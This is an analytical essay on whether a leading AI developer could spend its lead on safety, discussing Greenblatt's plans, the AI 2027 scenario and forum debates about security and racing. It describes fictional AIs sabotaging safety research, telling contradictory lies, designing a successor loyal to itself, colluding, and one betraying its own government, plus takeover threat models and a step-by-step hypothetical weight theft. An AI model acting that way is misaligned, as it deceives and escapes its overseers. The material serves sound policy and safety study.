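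Aschenbrenner would spend the time in that period because he expects AI to go from roughly human level to far beyond it in less than a year. As he explains in the chapter *Superalignment*, developers now train models partly by having people rate their answers. This stops working when a model writes a million lines of code in a programming language it has invented, because no rater can tell whether the code is safe. Developers would lose their main method of control just as failures became most dangerous. He hopes that developers can first align systems slightly smarter than people, then have millions of copies do the research needed to align the next generation. At each step, people would need time to check whether they could trust the results before starting another training run.

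Diverting computing power to safety work uses up a lead much as a delay does. If progress is proportional to computing power, a developer that moves half its computers to safety work for a year loses as much of its lead as one that stops development for six months. Aschenbrenner suggests that monitoring AI systems for dangerous behavior might also take as much computing power as running them.

Aschenbrenner says a two-year lead gives enough time to deal with the dangers, while a two-month lead leaves "no margin at all for safety". A six-month delay would reduce a two-year lead to 18 months, but it would reduce an eight-month lead to the two months he considers too short. His proposal therefore needs a lead of around a year or more. It also needs someone willing to use that lead for safety, and he does not say who would order the delay or what evidence would trigger it.

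### Greenblatt's plans

In October 2025, Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* sorted the possibilities by political will. Misalignment means that an AI has goals its developers did not intend, and Greenblatt most wants to stop such an AI from seizing control from people. He also described a Plan E, in which hardly anyone tries to reduce the risk.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time available | How they would use it |
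|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety while AI becomes more capable slowly and under control |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years of lead | A focused effort on safety |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months of lead | Work on misalignment, then a quick and possibly makeshift handoff to AI |
| D | A small team inside the company | No lead set aside | Use limited computing power to reduce risk, get safety research out of AI, and prepare for a handoff |
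| E | Almost nobody | None | Try to create more political will |

A handoff means letting AI systems take over developing their successors, keeping those successors safe and deciding strategy. Greenblatt expects humans to eventually become too slow for this work. He wants developers to hand it over deliberately, once they have good evidence that they can trust the systems.

Greenblatt's estimates of the risk that AI takes over run from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. The technology is the same across the plans, and the spread comes from how much people are willing to do about the danger. The estimates are personal judgments. Greenblatt came second among 413 entrants in a 2025 AI forecasting contest, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (July 2026), but no contest can yet check forecasts of an AI takeover.

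Only Plans B and C depend on a lead. Plan B needs stronger security than Plan C because its lead is over other countries, whose intelligence agencies will try to close it by theft. That calls for SL5 on the RAND scale. A company following Plan C has to worry about both spies and American competitors that could catch up through their own research. As in the 2013 race model, only its lead over the nearest rival matters.

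Under Plan A, the time comes from an agreement, so nobody has to be ahead. The plan still needs security, because a country could break the agreement by using stolen weights to start a secret project. Under Plan D, the safety team does not control how fast the company develops AI. A longer lead would help that team only if the company's leaders chose to give it some of the extra time.

Greenblatt concluded that people concerned about the risk should mostly try to bring about Plans C and D and make them work better, which makes the staff and leaders of AI companies very important.

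### Spending half of a nine-month lead

Suppose a company following Plan C has a nine-month lead and spends half of it working only on safety. It stops making its AI more capable for 4.5 months, then resumes with 4.5 months of lead left. If its AI systems triple the speed of safety research, the pause produces as much safety work as people alone would do in 13.5 months. Now suppose a theft cuts the lead to two months. The damage depends on when the theft happens and whether the company notices.

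| What happens | Length of pause | Lead after the pause | Safety work, in months at human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 13.5 |
| Theft before the pause, and the company notices | 1 month | 1 month | 3 |
| Theft before the pause, and the company does not notice | 4.5 months | The rival is 2.5 months ahead | 13.5 |
| Theft after the pause | 4.5 months | 2 months | 13.5 |

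If the company notices the theft and still spends half its lead, it loses 3.5 months of pause and more than three-quarters of the safety work. If it does not notice, it completes the safety work, but the rival overtakes it after two months. That work then does little good unless the rival uses it. A theft after the pause does the least harm, because the company has already used that time.

The company could also spend its entire lead. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed AI scenarios, consider this in a 2026 roadmap for Plan C. They describe the roadmap as rough research notes. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary by another writer, they say a responsible leader might stop, let its rivals overtake it, and offer its safety methods to whoever finishes first. Stopping would also show governments that the company takes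 the danger seriously. But chief executives would strongly resist stopping, and the new leader might not use the methods.

### When is a month worth most?

Greenblatt and Larsen would have a company with a lead wait to pause until its AI systems can do much of the safety research, rather than pause now. Their roadmap assumes a lead of 1 to 12 months. By default, the company keeps advancing until its AI could, with further work, automate both AI research and safety research. It then stops making the AI more capable and spends most of its lead getting the AI to do good safety work and checking whether people can trust it. The company keeps some of the lead for after it hands the work to the AI, which will also need time to proceed safely.

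Waiting helps because AI can do more of the research, and researchers can study the kind of system they are worried about instead of a weaker predecessor. Greenblatt estimates that safety research would go about three times as fast, on average, during the period when AI multiplies the labor behind AI research by 3 to 15. In one calculation, he raises the labor multiplier to the power of 0.6 because safety research is more confused and its results are harder to check. This gives a speedup of 1.9 at the start of the period and 5.1 at the end, so a month at the end would be worth about 2.6 times as much as a month at the start.

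The risk of waiting is that someone steals the lead first. In the nine-month example, pausing now for 4.5 months at human speed yields 4.5 months of safety work. Waiting yields 13.5 months if there is no theft and 3 if there is. Waiting is better on average unless the chance of theft is above about 86%. If AI makes safety research only 1.5 times as fast, instead of three times, that threshold drops to about 43%. The security expert Aschenbrenner quotes thought China would probably succeed in stealing from companies defending themselves alone, so whether to wait may depend on how useful AI is for safety work.

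There are other reasons to slow down earlier. The plan relies on developers keeping control of AI systems that may be trying to deceive them, and if their control methods stop working before the planned pause, they should stop sooner. The systems might also sabotage the research. More AI labor helps only as far as people can understand the results. Greenblatt and Larsen think human understanding will become the limit at about the point where they would pause, which is one reason not to wait longer.

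Work on data centers that can withstand state attackers has to start early in any case. Aschenbrenner warns that if a company reaches automated AI research without them, it must either continue and risk handing its model to China or wait for the security and risk losing its lead.

Poor security can also mean that an early slowdown gives up little of the American lead. If China progresses mainly by stealing American models and methods, slowing American development slows China too. Greenblatt and Larsen call such a slowdown "basically free" and suggest that American companies might then develop AI only as fast as China could on its own.

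Suppose American developers could automate AI research in one year, while China would need three years without stealing anything. With good security, the Americans could do it in one year and then have up to two years for safety work, with AI helping. With bad security, finishing in one year would give China the model too, so the Americans would do better to take nearly three years. They gain about two years either way, but good security lets them use that time after automating AI research, when it is worth most. This works only if all the American companies slow down together, because otherwise one of them will go ahead.

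### Would the leader really slow down?

Aschenbrenner asks for a margin of safety in the same chapter where he writes that "the United States must win". He believes that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, and that in a fast intelligence explosion a lead of a few months might be enough. Leaders who accept this have a strong reason to keep every month of their lead. He also reports that he argued against pausing AI, and that no AI company had shown much willingness to make significant sacrifices for safety. His evidence therefore gives little support to link 4, the claim that a leader will spend its lead on safety.

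The essay *Against Aschenbrenner* goes further and argues that describing AI as a contest for national survival makes the dangerous race more likely. On this view, governments that see a threat to the nation turn to military force and deterrence, when they could have treated AI as a threat to all of humanity.

Aschenbrenner has a partial answer. He calls hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful" because in a close race each side would fear that the other was secretly breaking it, and the reward for breaking it would be enormous. A leader two years ahead has much less to fear, so it can slow down without trusting anyone. Once it was clear that the United States would win, Washington could offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for limits on dangerous technology. This plan addresses fear as a motive for racing but not ambition,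 and a government that expects to control the most powerful technology in history may not want to wait six months for it. The offer would also come late, after a period in which Aschenbrenner expects strong incentives to attack a rival's data centers.

The blogger Scott Alexander defends a similar strategy in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He thinks the United States should keep its advantage in computing power, protect its secrets from Chinese spies and compete hard in deploying AI, and that safety regulation is compatible with all three. If he is right, a leader can be somewhat cautious without losing its lead, but Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that it will be. They expect companies to do something much less reasonable than what the two of them propose, and to keep making AI more capable until humans can no longer follow what is happening.

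### Can the leader see its lead running out?

In the nine-month example, the worst mistake was to keep pausing after an unnoticed theft. A company that spends half its estimated lead will be overtaken if the true lead is less than half the estimate. A theft may be hard to notice because a country that has stolen a model has good reason to hide it. A government following Plan B could use its intelligence agencies to detect one, which a company following Plan C lacks.

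A leader could reduce the danger by pausing for a month at a time or gradually moving computers to safety work, reviewing its estimate of its lead as it went. But if it had only a few months to spend, noticing a theft a month late could use them all up. Under Plan A, each country would monitor the other's data centers, so neither would have to guess as much.

### Are a few months enough?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, thinks researchers can probably solve alignment but not in three months, according to Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox's summary of a July 2026 interview. If he is right, the whole range of leads in Plan C may be too short or nearly so. Greenblatt and Larsen themselves say that a takeover by misaligned AI is "arguably the most likely outcome" of their proposal for Plan C, even though it assumes a responsible company in the lead.

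They argue that the plan makes the best use of limited time and that the company can use some of that time to gain more. It could have its AI develop ways for countries to verify an agreement, or demonstrate the dangers clearly enough to persuade governments to act. A few months of lead might then allow several years of slower development, turning Plan C into Plan B or Plan A.

Greenblatt has since put more public effort into Plan A. He co-wrote *AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that Plan A is unlikely to happen but worth pushing for. His emphasis has changed more than his opinion, since he had already given Plan A the lowest risk when he compared the plans in 2025.

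The disagreement with Aschenbrenner is sharper over secrets. A supplement to the scenario, *AI 2040 transparency plan*, recommends protecting weights against the most capable states but making nearly all research methods public. Secret methods are AI companies' main advantage over each other, so each has a strong reason to race to find better ones. If every discovery became public immediately, that reason would largely disappear. Outside researchers could also check whether a company's safety claims were sound.

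The supplement also roughly estimates how much progress in methods would leak under each arrangement. Even if research were public, only about 67% would leak, because some of the progress consists of large datasets that would stay inside. About 47% would leak if researchers worked in a secure area but went home, and about 14% if they could neither leave nor communicate with anyone outside. These are guesses by people who say they are not security experts, and they assume Chinese auditors inside the data centers, so a purely American project might leak less. Even so, they suggest that the secure offices Aschenbrenner wants would leak much of this progress as long as researchers could go home.

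Publishing everything would also deprive companies of extremely valuable property and the United States of much of its lead over China, according to *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a staff member at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The writer expects a more limited system based on outside audits. A country that publishes its methods has less of a lead to spend on safety work, so the proposal makes sense only if an agreement provides the time for that work instead.

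## The AI 2027 scenario: a stolen model, then a choice

Greenblatt's Plan C supposes that the leading company has between two and nine months of lead to use. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows OpenBrain, a fictional American developer with a Chinese rival called DeepCent. OpenBrain is six months ahead of China until a theft cuts its lead to two months, and it then has to decide whether to give up the rest. The story has two endings, depending on how a committee votes.

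The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, asking at each point what would happen next. According to the online edition, the project also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

### How China takes the model

At the start of 2026, OpenBrain is at SL2, like most fast-growing technology companies. Its AI, Agent-1, already speeds up the company's work on research methods by 50%, and a thief who stole it could speed up their own work by nearly as much. By mid-2026 OpenBrain reaches SL3, which is still too weak to stop a state. Its security team is capable, but early on the company mostly blocks security measures that would slow research.

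China is about six months behind, with 12% of the world's AI computing power, and its government starts merging the country's AI companies around DeepCent. Chinese intelligence regularly obtains OpenBrain's research methods. It thinks it could steal the weights too, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. It decides to wait for a better model than Agent-1, even though theft may no longer be possible by then. In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the speed of its work on methods, and in February China steals it.

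In the online edition, an insider with administrator access, who may be willing, coerced or unaware, gives the attackers a way into about 25 servers that run copies of the model. The attackers extract encryption keys by exploiting information the chips leak as they work, then wait for a routine update. Each server then sends out about 4% of the model, roughly 100 gigabytes, at less than a gigabyte a second to avoid a large spike in traffic. Each piece leaves in a couple of minutes, and the active part of the theft takes less than two hours.

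Brundage's ten-gigabyte daily limit on outgoing data would have stopped the theft, since copying out a three-terabyte model would take 300 days. But OpenBrain trains its models across several data centers, and the links between them have to carry weights quickly. After the theft, it closes most outside connections but leaves these links open because restricting them would slow research too much. It adds more monitoring and another layer of encryption to them instead.

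In the scenario, as in RAND's view, secrets are harder to protect than weights. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, grades the two separately. In December 2026, OpenBrain is at security level 3 for its weights and level 2 for its secrets. About 2,000 employees have access to its most valuable recent methods, and 20 of those employees are leaking to China. OpenBrain doesn't reach level 5 for both until December 2027, by which time it has cut the number of employees with access to 100.

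### What Washington does about it

An AI that monitors network traffic spots the theft, and OpenBrain tells the White House. Military and intelligence staff join the company's security team. The president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but China has already moved 40% of its AI computing power into a zone cut off from outside networks, and the attacks do little damage. Both countries move forces around Taiwan.

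In May the government requires security clearances for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models. The company sidelines or fires some foreigners and people with suspect political views. It does the same to some AI safety sympathizers because it fears they might become whistleblowers. The rules that protect the lead therefore remove some of the people most likely to argue for using it to take more time for safety. One spy still gets through and passes on the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4 before being caught through wiretaps in August.

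By then Washington has plans to seize other American companies' data centers for OpenBrain, and has asked the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese ones. China, which expects to lose, wants an arms control treaty, but American diplomats are not interested.

The table shows the two companies during these events and in both endings. The research speed-up is how many times faster a company improves its methods with AI's help than without it. It excludes growth in computing power, which the authors think accounts for about half of AI progress. The figures for December 2026 and for the race ending come mainly from Dean.

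| Point in the story | OpenBrain's lead | Research speed-up (OpenBrain / DeepCent) | OpenBrain's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the theft, December 2026 | About 6 months | 2 / 1.5 | About twice DeepCent's |
| August 2027 | 2 months | 25 / 10 | 20% of the world's, against 10% |
| Race ending, late 2027 | 3 months | 1,000 / 200 | Not given |
| Slowdown ending, late 2027 | None | 20 / not given | 50%, against 10% |
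| Slowdown ending, February 2028 | Small but growing | 200 / 150 | 50%, against 10% |

China is still behind after stealing Agent-2. DeepCent has the same model but fewer and worse chips, so by August it is moving at about half OpenBrain's pace. The remaining lead also represents a lot of progress, because at speed-ups of 25 to 50 times, two months bring as much progress in methods as four to eight years used to.

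### One committee, two endings

In September, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research and thinking about deception. They want to stop using it and have an older model design a more transparent replacement. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. Then a whistleblower gives the team's memo to the *New York Times*. The public is furious, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of OpenBrain managers and government officials to run the project.

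The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending, and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending. The lead and the evidence are the same in both, so two members' votes decide which ending follows.

If OpenBrain races, it makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than to people. By November the lead has grown to three months, and China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" He agrees, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone.

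If OpenBrain slows down, it first cuts the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate. It brings in several dozen outside researchers, which gives it five times as much expertise in alignment. The researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its earlier work and catch them telling contradictory lies, which is enough evidence to shut it down. The team then builds Safer-1, a model that reasons in plain English so that people can read what it is planning. Safer-1 speeds up research only 20 times, compared with 70 for Agent-4. It still has the wrong goals, but it can't hide them, and researchers use it to find out which training methods work. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is transparent and aligned.

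All this costs OpenBrain its whole lead. By December 2027, the two companies' AIs are about equally capable.

### What else the slowdown needs

The rest of the slowdown ending depends on computing power. With the lead nearly gone, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the AGI projects of five other American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. The other companies' leaders cooperate because they get a place in the merged project. Even with this advantage, and with American cyberattacks slowing DeepCent by 40%, OpenBrain is only slightly ahead in February 2028.

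Pooling so much power in one project creates a danger that a few people could secretly make the AI loyal to themselves. The committee therefore has to approve any change to the AI's instructions, and every member can read the records of how the others use it. Security has reached SL4 to SL5, so China can't simply steal the safer models and erase the advantage again.

In December, China wants both sides to slow down and considers war if it can't get a slowdown, but neither government trusts the other's promises. In February, the US president decides to try to win outright. Only in July 2028, after both sides have built superhuman AI, do they agree to replace their chips with ones that run a jointly designed AI, which will enforce the treaty. The two sides' AIs negotiate the deal, and China's AI secretly betrays its own government.

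So the two-month lead gives OpenBrain time to decide to stop and to make the first repairs. Computing power taken from American competitors makes the rest possible, but time still runs short. In April 2028 some of OpenBrain's alignment researchers beg for more time, and the company refuses because DeepCent is close behind. The ending also depends on a good deal of technical luck. OpenBrain goes from the vote to an aligned model in about three months, a pace that Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, now doubts is possible.

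### If nobody had stolen Agent-2

*AI 2027* has no branch without the theft, so we can only infer from its figures how large OpenBrain's lead would have been. AI doubles the speed of OpenBrain's work on methods in December 2026. If DeepCent had stayed six months behind, it would have reached that point in June 2027. With the stolen model, it has a fourfold speed-up by April. At the October vote, OpenBrain would therefore probably have been at least six months ahead of China instead of two.

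It could then have spent two months on the same repairs and still had about four months left. The main argument against slowing down would have been much weaker, and the researchers who begged for more time in April might have been given it.

But OpenBrain's lead over other American companies would not have been any longer. In July 2027, those companies release AIs close to the automated coder that OpenBrain had in January, so they are about six months behind, or less if they have better models that they haven't released. With rivals that close, OpenBrain could not have used all of a longer lead over China without an agreement or a merger among the American companies.

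The theft also prompts the government to get involved in OpenBrain's security. Without the theft, the company might have stayed near SL3 through the summer, and China might have stolen Agent-3 or Agent-4 just before the vote. To avoid any theft, OpenBrain would have needed something close to SL5 by early 2027, which would probably have meant slower research in 2026.

It is also unclear whether the committee would have used a longer lead for safety. In the race ending, OpenBrain's leaders treat a growing lead as a reason to refuse a pause. With a six-month lead, they could have reasoned the same way, and China would have had even less to bargain with.

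### A scenario as evidence

A scenario can show that a sequence of events is coherent, which is useful when people doubt that a theft could matter or that a leader would have any choice. Coherence doesn't make the sequence likely, though, because a long story with many specific steps almost certainly won't happen as told. AI 2027 itself says that AI progress during 2027 could be up to about five times slower or faster than it describes.

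The two endings don't deserve equal weight, either. The authors wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them. They then wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely leave people in control from the same starting point. OpenBrain spends its lead on safety in that ending because the authors were looking for a way for things to go well. The ending is therefore hardly evidence for link 4, the claim that a leader will spend its lead on safety. The AI Futures Project says in a note in the online edition that the ending is not a recommendation. The authors think slowing down is the better choice at the vote but don't endorse much of what follows.

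The theft has better support. Dean reports that at a security workshop in November 2024, 21 of 27 people agreed that a state would probably steal a frontier model's weights from an American company before 2030. The group was small and had chosen to attend a workshop on AI security, so it may have been unusually worried. Participants in a January 2026 workshop reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) were also concerned, and thought many labs still had security closer to that of a university or a startup. Dean's forecast of level 3 for weights in December 2026 is close to the actual grades OpenAI and Anthropic received that month.

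The events after the theft are more doubtful. OpenBrain notices at once, but ten people at another workshop estimated only about a 47% chance that the US government would learn of such a theft within a month. Dean raised the figure slightly because he expected officials to be paying closer attention by then. If OpenBrain had not noticed, it could have paused for too long and let China overtake it.

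China might also steal more than once. Limits on outgoing data work less well if developers switch to smaller, more intensively trained models, or if thieves learn to compress the files. But OpenBrain builds only about three major models before its security becomes strong, so there are few to steal.

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* describes a scenario in which OpenBrain is only about a month ahead of its American competitors. China steals Agent-2 in this scenario too, but this isn't independent evidence that such a theft is likely, because the scenario takes its companies and models from AI 2027.

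The AI 2027 team has revised its dates several times. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and Lifland and Kokotajlo raised that figure to about 75% in July. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They used METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. That would put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

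None of these revisions makes the slowdown ending more likely, but the last one makes a theft more worrying. In Dean's forecast, the security of OpenBrain's weights rises from level 3 in April 2027 to level 4 by August, partly because Washington has discovered the theft. If AI stays five months ahead of the scenario, something like Agent-4 would arrive in April instead of September. Real companies would then be protecting it with level 3 security, unless they improved their defenses faster than OpenBrain did and without a theft to prompt them.

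## A forum debate: does being able to steal each other's models restrain racing?

In *AI 2027*, a stolen model leaves the American leader with less time for safety. Some people who worry about AI risk suspect that easy theft could also do some good, because a developer has less reason to rush to build a model that its rivals will soon steal. They have debated this mostly in quick posts and comments on two websites, the EA Forum and LessWrong, often saying they are unsure. If the suspicion is right, better security could speed up the race instead of slowing it as intended.

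### What is winning worth if anyone can copy the winner?

Peter Jordan's EA Forum post *Securing AI Labs could actually make things worse* compares two extreme worlds. In one, anyone can easily steal any trained model, so training one brings no profit or military advantage. Hardly anyone invests much, and AGI arrives only if some rich group pays for it as a gift to everyone. In the other world, theft is impossible. The first company or country to build AGI could dominate everyone else, so they all have a huge incentive to race. The real world lies in between. Jordan worries that each improvement in security leaves fewer people able to steal a model, which makes investing and racing more attractive.

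Security also makes losing the race worse, because a country that can't steal the winner's model may face a much stronger rival for years instead of soon having the same model.

A small formula combines the two effects. Let V be the value of each month ahead, L the cost of each month behind, and m the number of months before the loser catches up. The difference between winning and losing is then

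(V + L) × m.

Suppose V is $2 billion and L is $1 billion. If theft closes the gap in two months, winning instead of losing is worth $6 billion. If good security keeps the gap open for 12 months, it is worth $36 billion. Suppose also that a developer could raise its chance of winning by 30 percentage points by spending $5 billion on a sprint. That increase is worth $1.8 billion with easy theft and $10.8 billion with good security, so the developer would sprint only if security were good.

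The formula gives every month of lead the same value. That is reasonable for a company selling subscriptions, but perhaps not for a country close to superintelligence. If two months were enough to disable a rival's AI projects, the loser would never get to use a stolen model, so the prospect of theft would not discourage anyone from racing.

Jordan mentions another possible benefit of weak security. Developers may decide not to build the most dangerous capabilities if they expect criminals to get hold of them. But Jordan also grants that people who worry mainly about misuse have a much stronger reason to want security.

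### Habryka's two reasons to doubt security

The fullest discussion is a LessWrong thread that was online by November 2024. It began with a comment by tlevin, who works for an organization that funds AI policy projects. tlevin argued that once a model can greatly speed up research, the most important requirements are that the public knows the model exists and sees at least part of the developer's argument that it is safe, and that nobody can steal it. In tlevin's view, if several developers had such a model, each would be under heavy pressure to rush.

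Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, questioned the second requirement. He said he didn't know whether security makes a race better or worse, and gave two reasons for doubt.

Habryka's main reason is that fear of being behind drives developers to race. Suppose two developers are level, but each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is far ahead. If that worries them enough, each will invest more. Each then sees the other's spending rise and invests more again, although both would have preferred not to. If they could take each other's models, they would know that they were level. Habryka compared this to knowing how many nuclear weapons an opponent has, and guessed that the best arrangement would be for the major powers to have access to each other's models.

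Habryka's other reason, which is close to Jordan's, is that a developer is less tempted to rush ahead if it expects its opponents to catch up almost immediately. He thought this benefit was real but smaller than the first.

tlevin pointed out several ways in which the nuclear comparison fails. Counting a rival's warheads doesn't give you warheads, but taking its model gives you the model. Warheads don't help much in building more warheads, whereas a model can do much of the research for its successor. And a country with several thousand warheads gains almost nothing from having more, while a country that has a powerful model and doesn't use it to build a better one may lose to a rival that does. Habryka agreed that letting more people use the best model for AI research was an important danger. But he expected computing power to matter more than weights, which would make AI more like nuclear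 weapons than tlevin thought.

They also disagreed about how afraid rivals are likely to be. tlevin expected companies to underestimate how close their competitors are to superintelligence, because they underestimate how close they are themselves. Poor information would then leave them less worried than they should be. Habryka thought this might be true at the time but could reverse suddenly, as the response to Covid did when governments went from doing too little to doing far too much.

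The value of seeing a rival depends on how close the rival is and how it behaves. In the 2013 race model, a leader that learns a competitor is close can become less careful. In the online race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players who had been careful were more likely to take risks after seeing their opponent do so.

A second theoretical paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Racing to Ruin*, supports Habryka on one important point. In its model, two equal firms develop a dangerous technology until each decides to stop for good. Each earns more if it is ahead, but a disaster would end both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past a certain level of danger, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and stop too. If the firms learn this too slowly, both may keep going until disaster is certain.

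Even here, better visibility doesn't always help. When the firms are only moderately confident that their rival is rational, getting news faster can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first. If news arrives even faster, stopping works again. If they have very little confidence in each other's rationality, they race until the disaster happens.

Firms in this model benefit from seeing that a rival has stopped, but stolen weights are weak evidence of that. They show what the rival could do on the day of the theft, but not whether it is now training something better. A spy who could see how busy the rival's data centers were would learn more, even without stealing the weights.

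### Theft first, security later

Ryan Greenblatt, whose Plans B and C depend on a protected lead, answered that the question is when very strong security arrives, not whether to have security at all.

He thought one sequence of events would be especially bad. For commercial reasons, a company with weak security builds a model that makes AI research perhaps ten times faster, despite the risk of theft. China steals the model at once, and the US government then locks down the company. Later models are safe from theft, but China's research is now much faster too, so the United States races to build AI far smarter than people to stay ahead. If the strong security had been ready earlier, the United States would have had a longer lead and a better position in negotiations. *AI 2027* follows much the same sequence.

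Adding how close the rivals are to the formula shows why the order matters. A sprint is worth little to either side if one is so far ahead that it will almost certainly win anyway. The table uses the same invented values as before, but assumes that a sprint changes the chance of winning by only 3 percentage points when one side is far ahead.

| Situation | Change in the chance of winning | Months before the loser catches up | Value of a sprint |
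|---|---|---|---|
| Easy theft throughout | 30 points | 2 | $1.8 billion |
| Early security, one side far ahead | 3 points | 12 | $1.1 billion |
| Early security, rivals level | 30 points | 12 | $10.8 billion |
| Theft, then strong security | 30 points | 12 | $10.8 billion |

If a sprint costs $5 billion, it is worthwhile only when the rivals are close and the winner can keep its lead. Early security prevents a sprint if the leader is already well ahead. When rivals are level, as the leading American companies nearly are, early security gives them more reason to race because the winner can keep its lead, so Habryka and Jordan have the stronger argument. A theft followed by a lockdown is worse than either easy theft or an early lockdown with a clear leader, because the theft closes the gap and the lockdown then lets the next winner keep its lead.

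Habryka doubted that the lockdown would ever come. He wrote that protecting weights from the most capable states would be an unprecedented achievement, and that attackers have a great advantage over any system that needs the internet or that thousands of people can use. The latest security reviews support him so far, since they still put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. But even an imperfect lockdown could cause trouble. If China believes it is about to lose access to American models, it has a reason to steal what it can and start racing.

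Another argument for leaving security until later is that a developer that suddenly needed it might have to stop work to install it, causing an unplanned pause. Greenblatt doubted that the developer would stop, especially if AI was advancing quickly. He also thought the pause might come at the wrong time, since a developer would do better to pause once it had AI capable of transforming research.

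### Recalculating tlevin's example

tlevin supported the case for security with a worked example. X, a company or country, has an AI that can automate 90% of AI research. At full speed, X needs four months to train a much better model and another four to reach superintelligence. Its rival, Y, has a fifth of the computing power. If Y gets X's model, each of the two steps takes Y 20 months. If it doesn't, it first needs about 18 months to build a similar model, with an 80% chance that this takes between 12 and 24.

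Neither side knows the other's speed exactly. X thinks there is an 80% chance that one of Y's steps takes between 5 and 80 months. tlevin takes the bottom of that range as the time X can safely count on after a theft. Without a theft, Y would also need at least 12 months to build its own model, which gives X a total of 17. X needs eight months at full speed, so with 17 months it could spend slightly more than half its computing power on safety, but with five it could spend none.

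This calculation mistakenly uses the range for one step, 5 to 80 months, when Y has to take two. If a fast first step means that the second will be fast too, the range for both steps is 10 to 160 months. If the steps are independent, Y is less likely to be fast on both, and the bottom of the range rises to about 18 months, assuming that the possible times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The table shows how much safety work X could fit in if it needs eight months at full speed and half the computing power means half the speed.

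| | tlevin's figures | Corrected, steps go together | Corrected, steps independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe time after a theft | 5 months | 10 months | 18 months |
| Safe time without a theft | 17 months | 22 months | 30 months |
| Computing power X can spare after a theft | None | 20% | 56% |
| Computing power X can spare without a theft | 53% | 64% | 73% |

The conclusion holds in a weaker form. X still loses 12 months to a theft, but it is no longer forced to race at full speed, and in the last column it can do a lot of safety work even after losing its model. X might also be slower than it expects. If its own two steps took 16 months, the slow end of its range when the steps go together, it would have no time to spare after a theft, and even without a theft it could put only 27% of its computing power into safety.

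tlevin wrote that after a theft both sides would think Y could easily win. The ranges imply lower odds than that. If the steps go together for each side, and one side's luck doesn't affect the other's, Y has about a 9% chance of finishing first while X runs at full speed. If X gives half its computing power to safety, Y's chance rises to about 22%. Without the theft, the figures are under 1% and about 5%. A government that thought losing would be nearly as bad as extinction might still refuse to take a 22% risk, so the theft could easily decide whether X slows down.

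Y's share of computing power matters as much as the theft, which does the most damage when Y already has plenty of chips. Giving Y a fifth of X's computing power is fair for the two countries as a whole, since *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power and China 15%. But one American company has far less than the national total, and China could pool its chips. If Y had half of X's computing power, as DeepCent does for much of *AI 2027*, X could safely count on only four months after a theft, even with the slip corrected and the steps going together. Without the theft, X would have 16 months, enough to spend half its computing power on safety.

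The example also depends on X using the extra time well. tlevin hoped that X would negotiate with Y during those months, work out ways to verify promises, and offer to share benefits and power. But tlevin worried much more about X working in secret and trying to seize enormous power, which is why the original comment asked for transparency along with security. tlevin also said that having more AGI projects would be better if AI is unlikely to have dangerous goals of its own, if people are likely to use it to seize power, or if being slightly ahead gives no overwhelming advantage.

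### Did weak security discourage investment?

Jordan objected that if theft takes away the reward for building AGI, nobody should be investing much at current levels of security. Yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion with the explicit goal of building it.

The problem has grown since then. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that AI companies could barely defend themselves against amateurs using other people's hacking tools. AI Lab Watch found that only Anthropic planned to protect its most important weights from states, and it doubted Anthropic's plan. Investors could read these warnings, yet Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a total of $650 billion that year. Microsoft had spent about $80 billion in 2025. In China, Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years.

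The most likely explanation is that foreign spies don't take a company's customers. A Chinese agency that stole an American model could use it for research or weapons, but it couldn't openly sell it to American banks and hospitals. To compete, a thief would need enough chips to serve millions of users, and within months it would also need to steal the next model. Suppose investors expect a $40 billion project to bring in $100 billion. If theft by a state cost the company a tenth of those sales, the project would still make a $50 billion profit, even if the theft were certain. Theft would have to wipe out 60% of sales to eliminate the profit.

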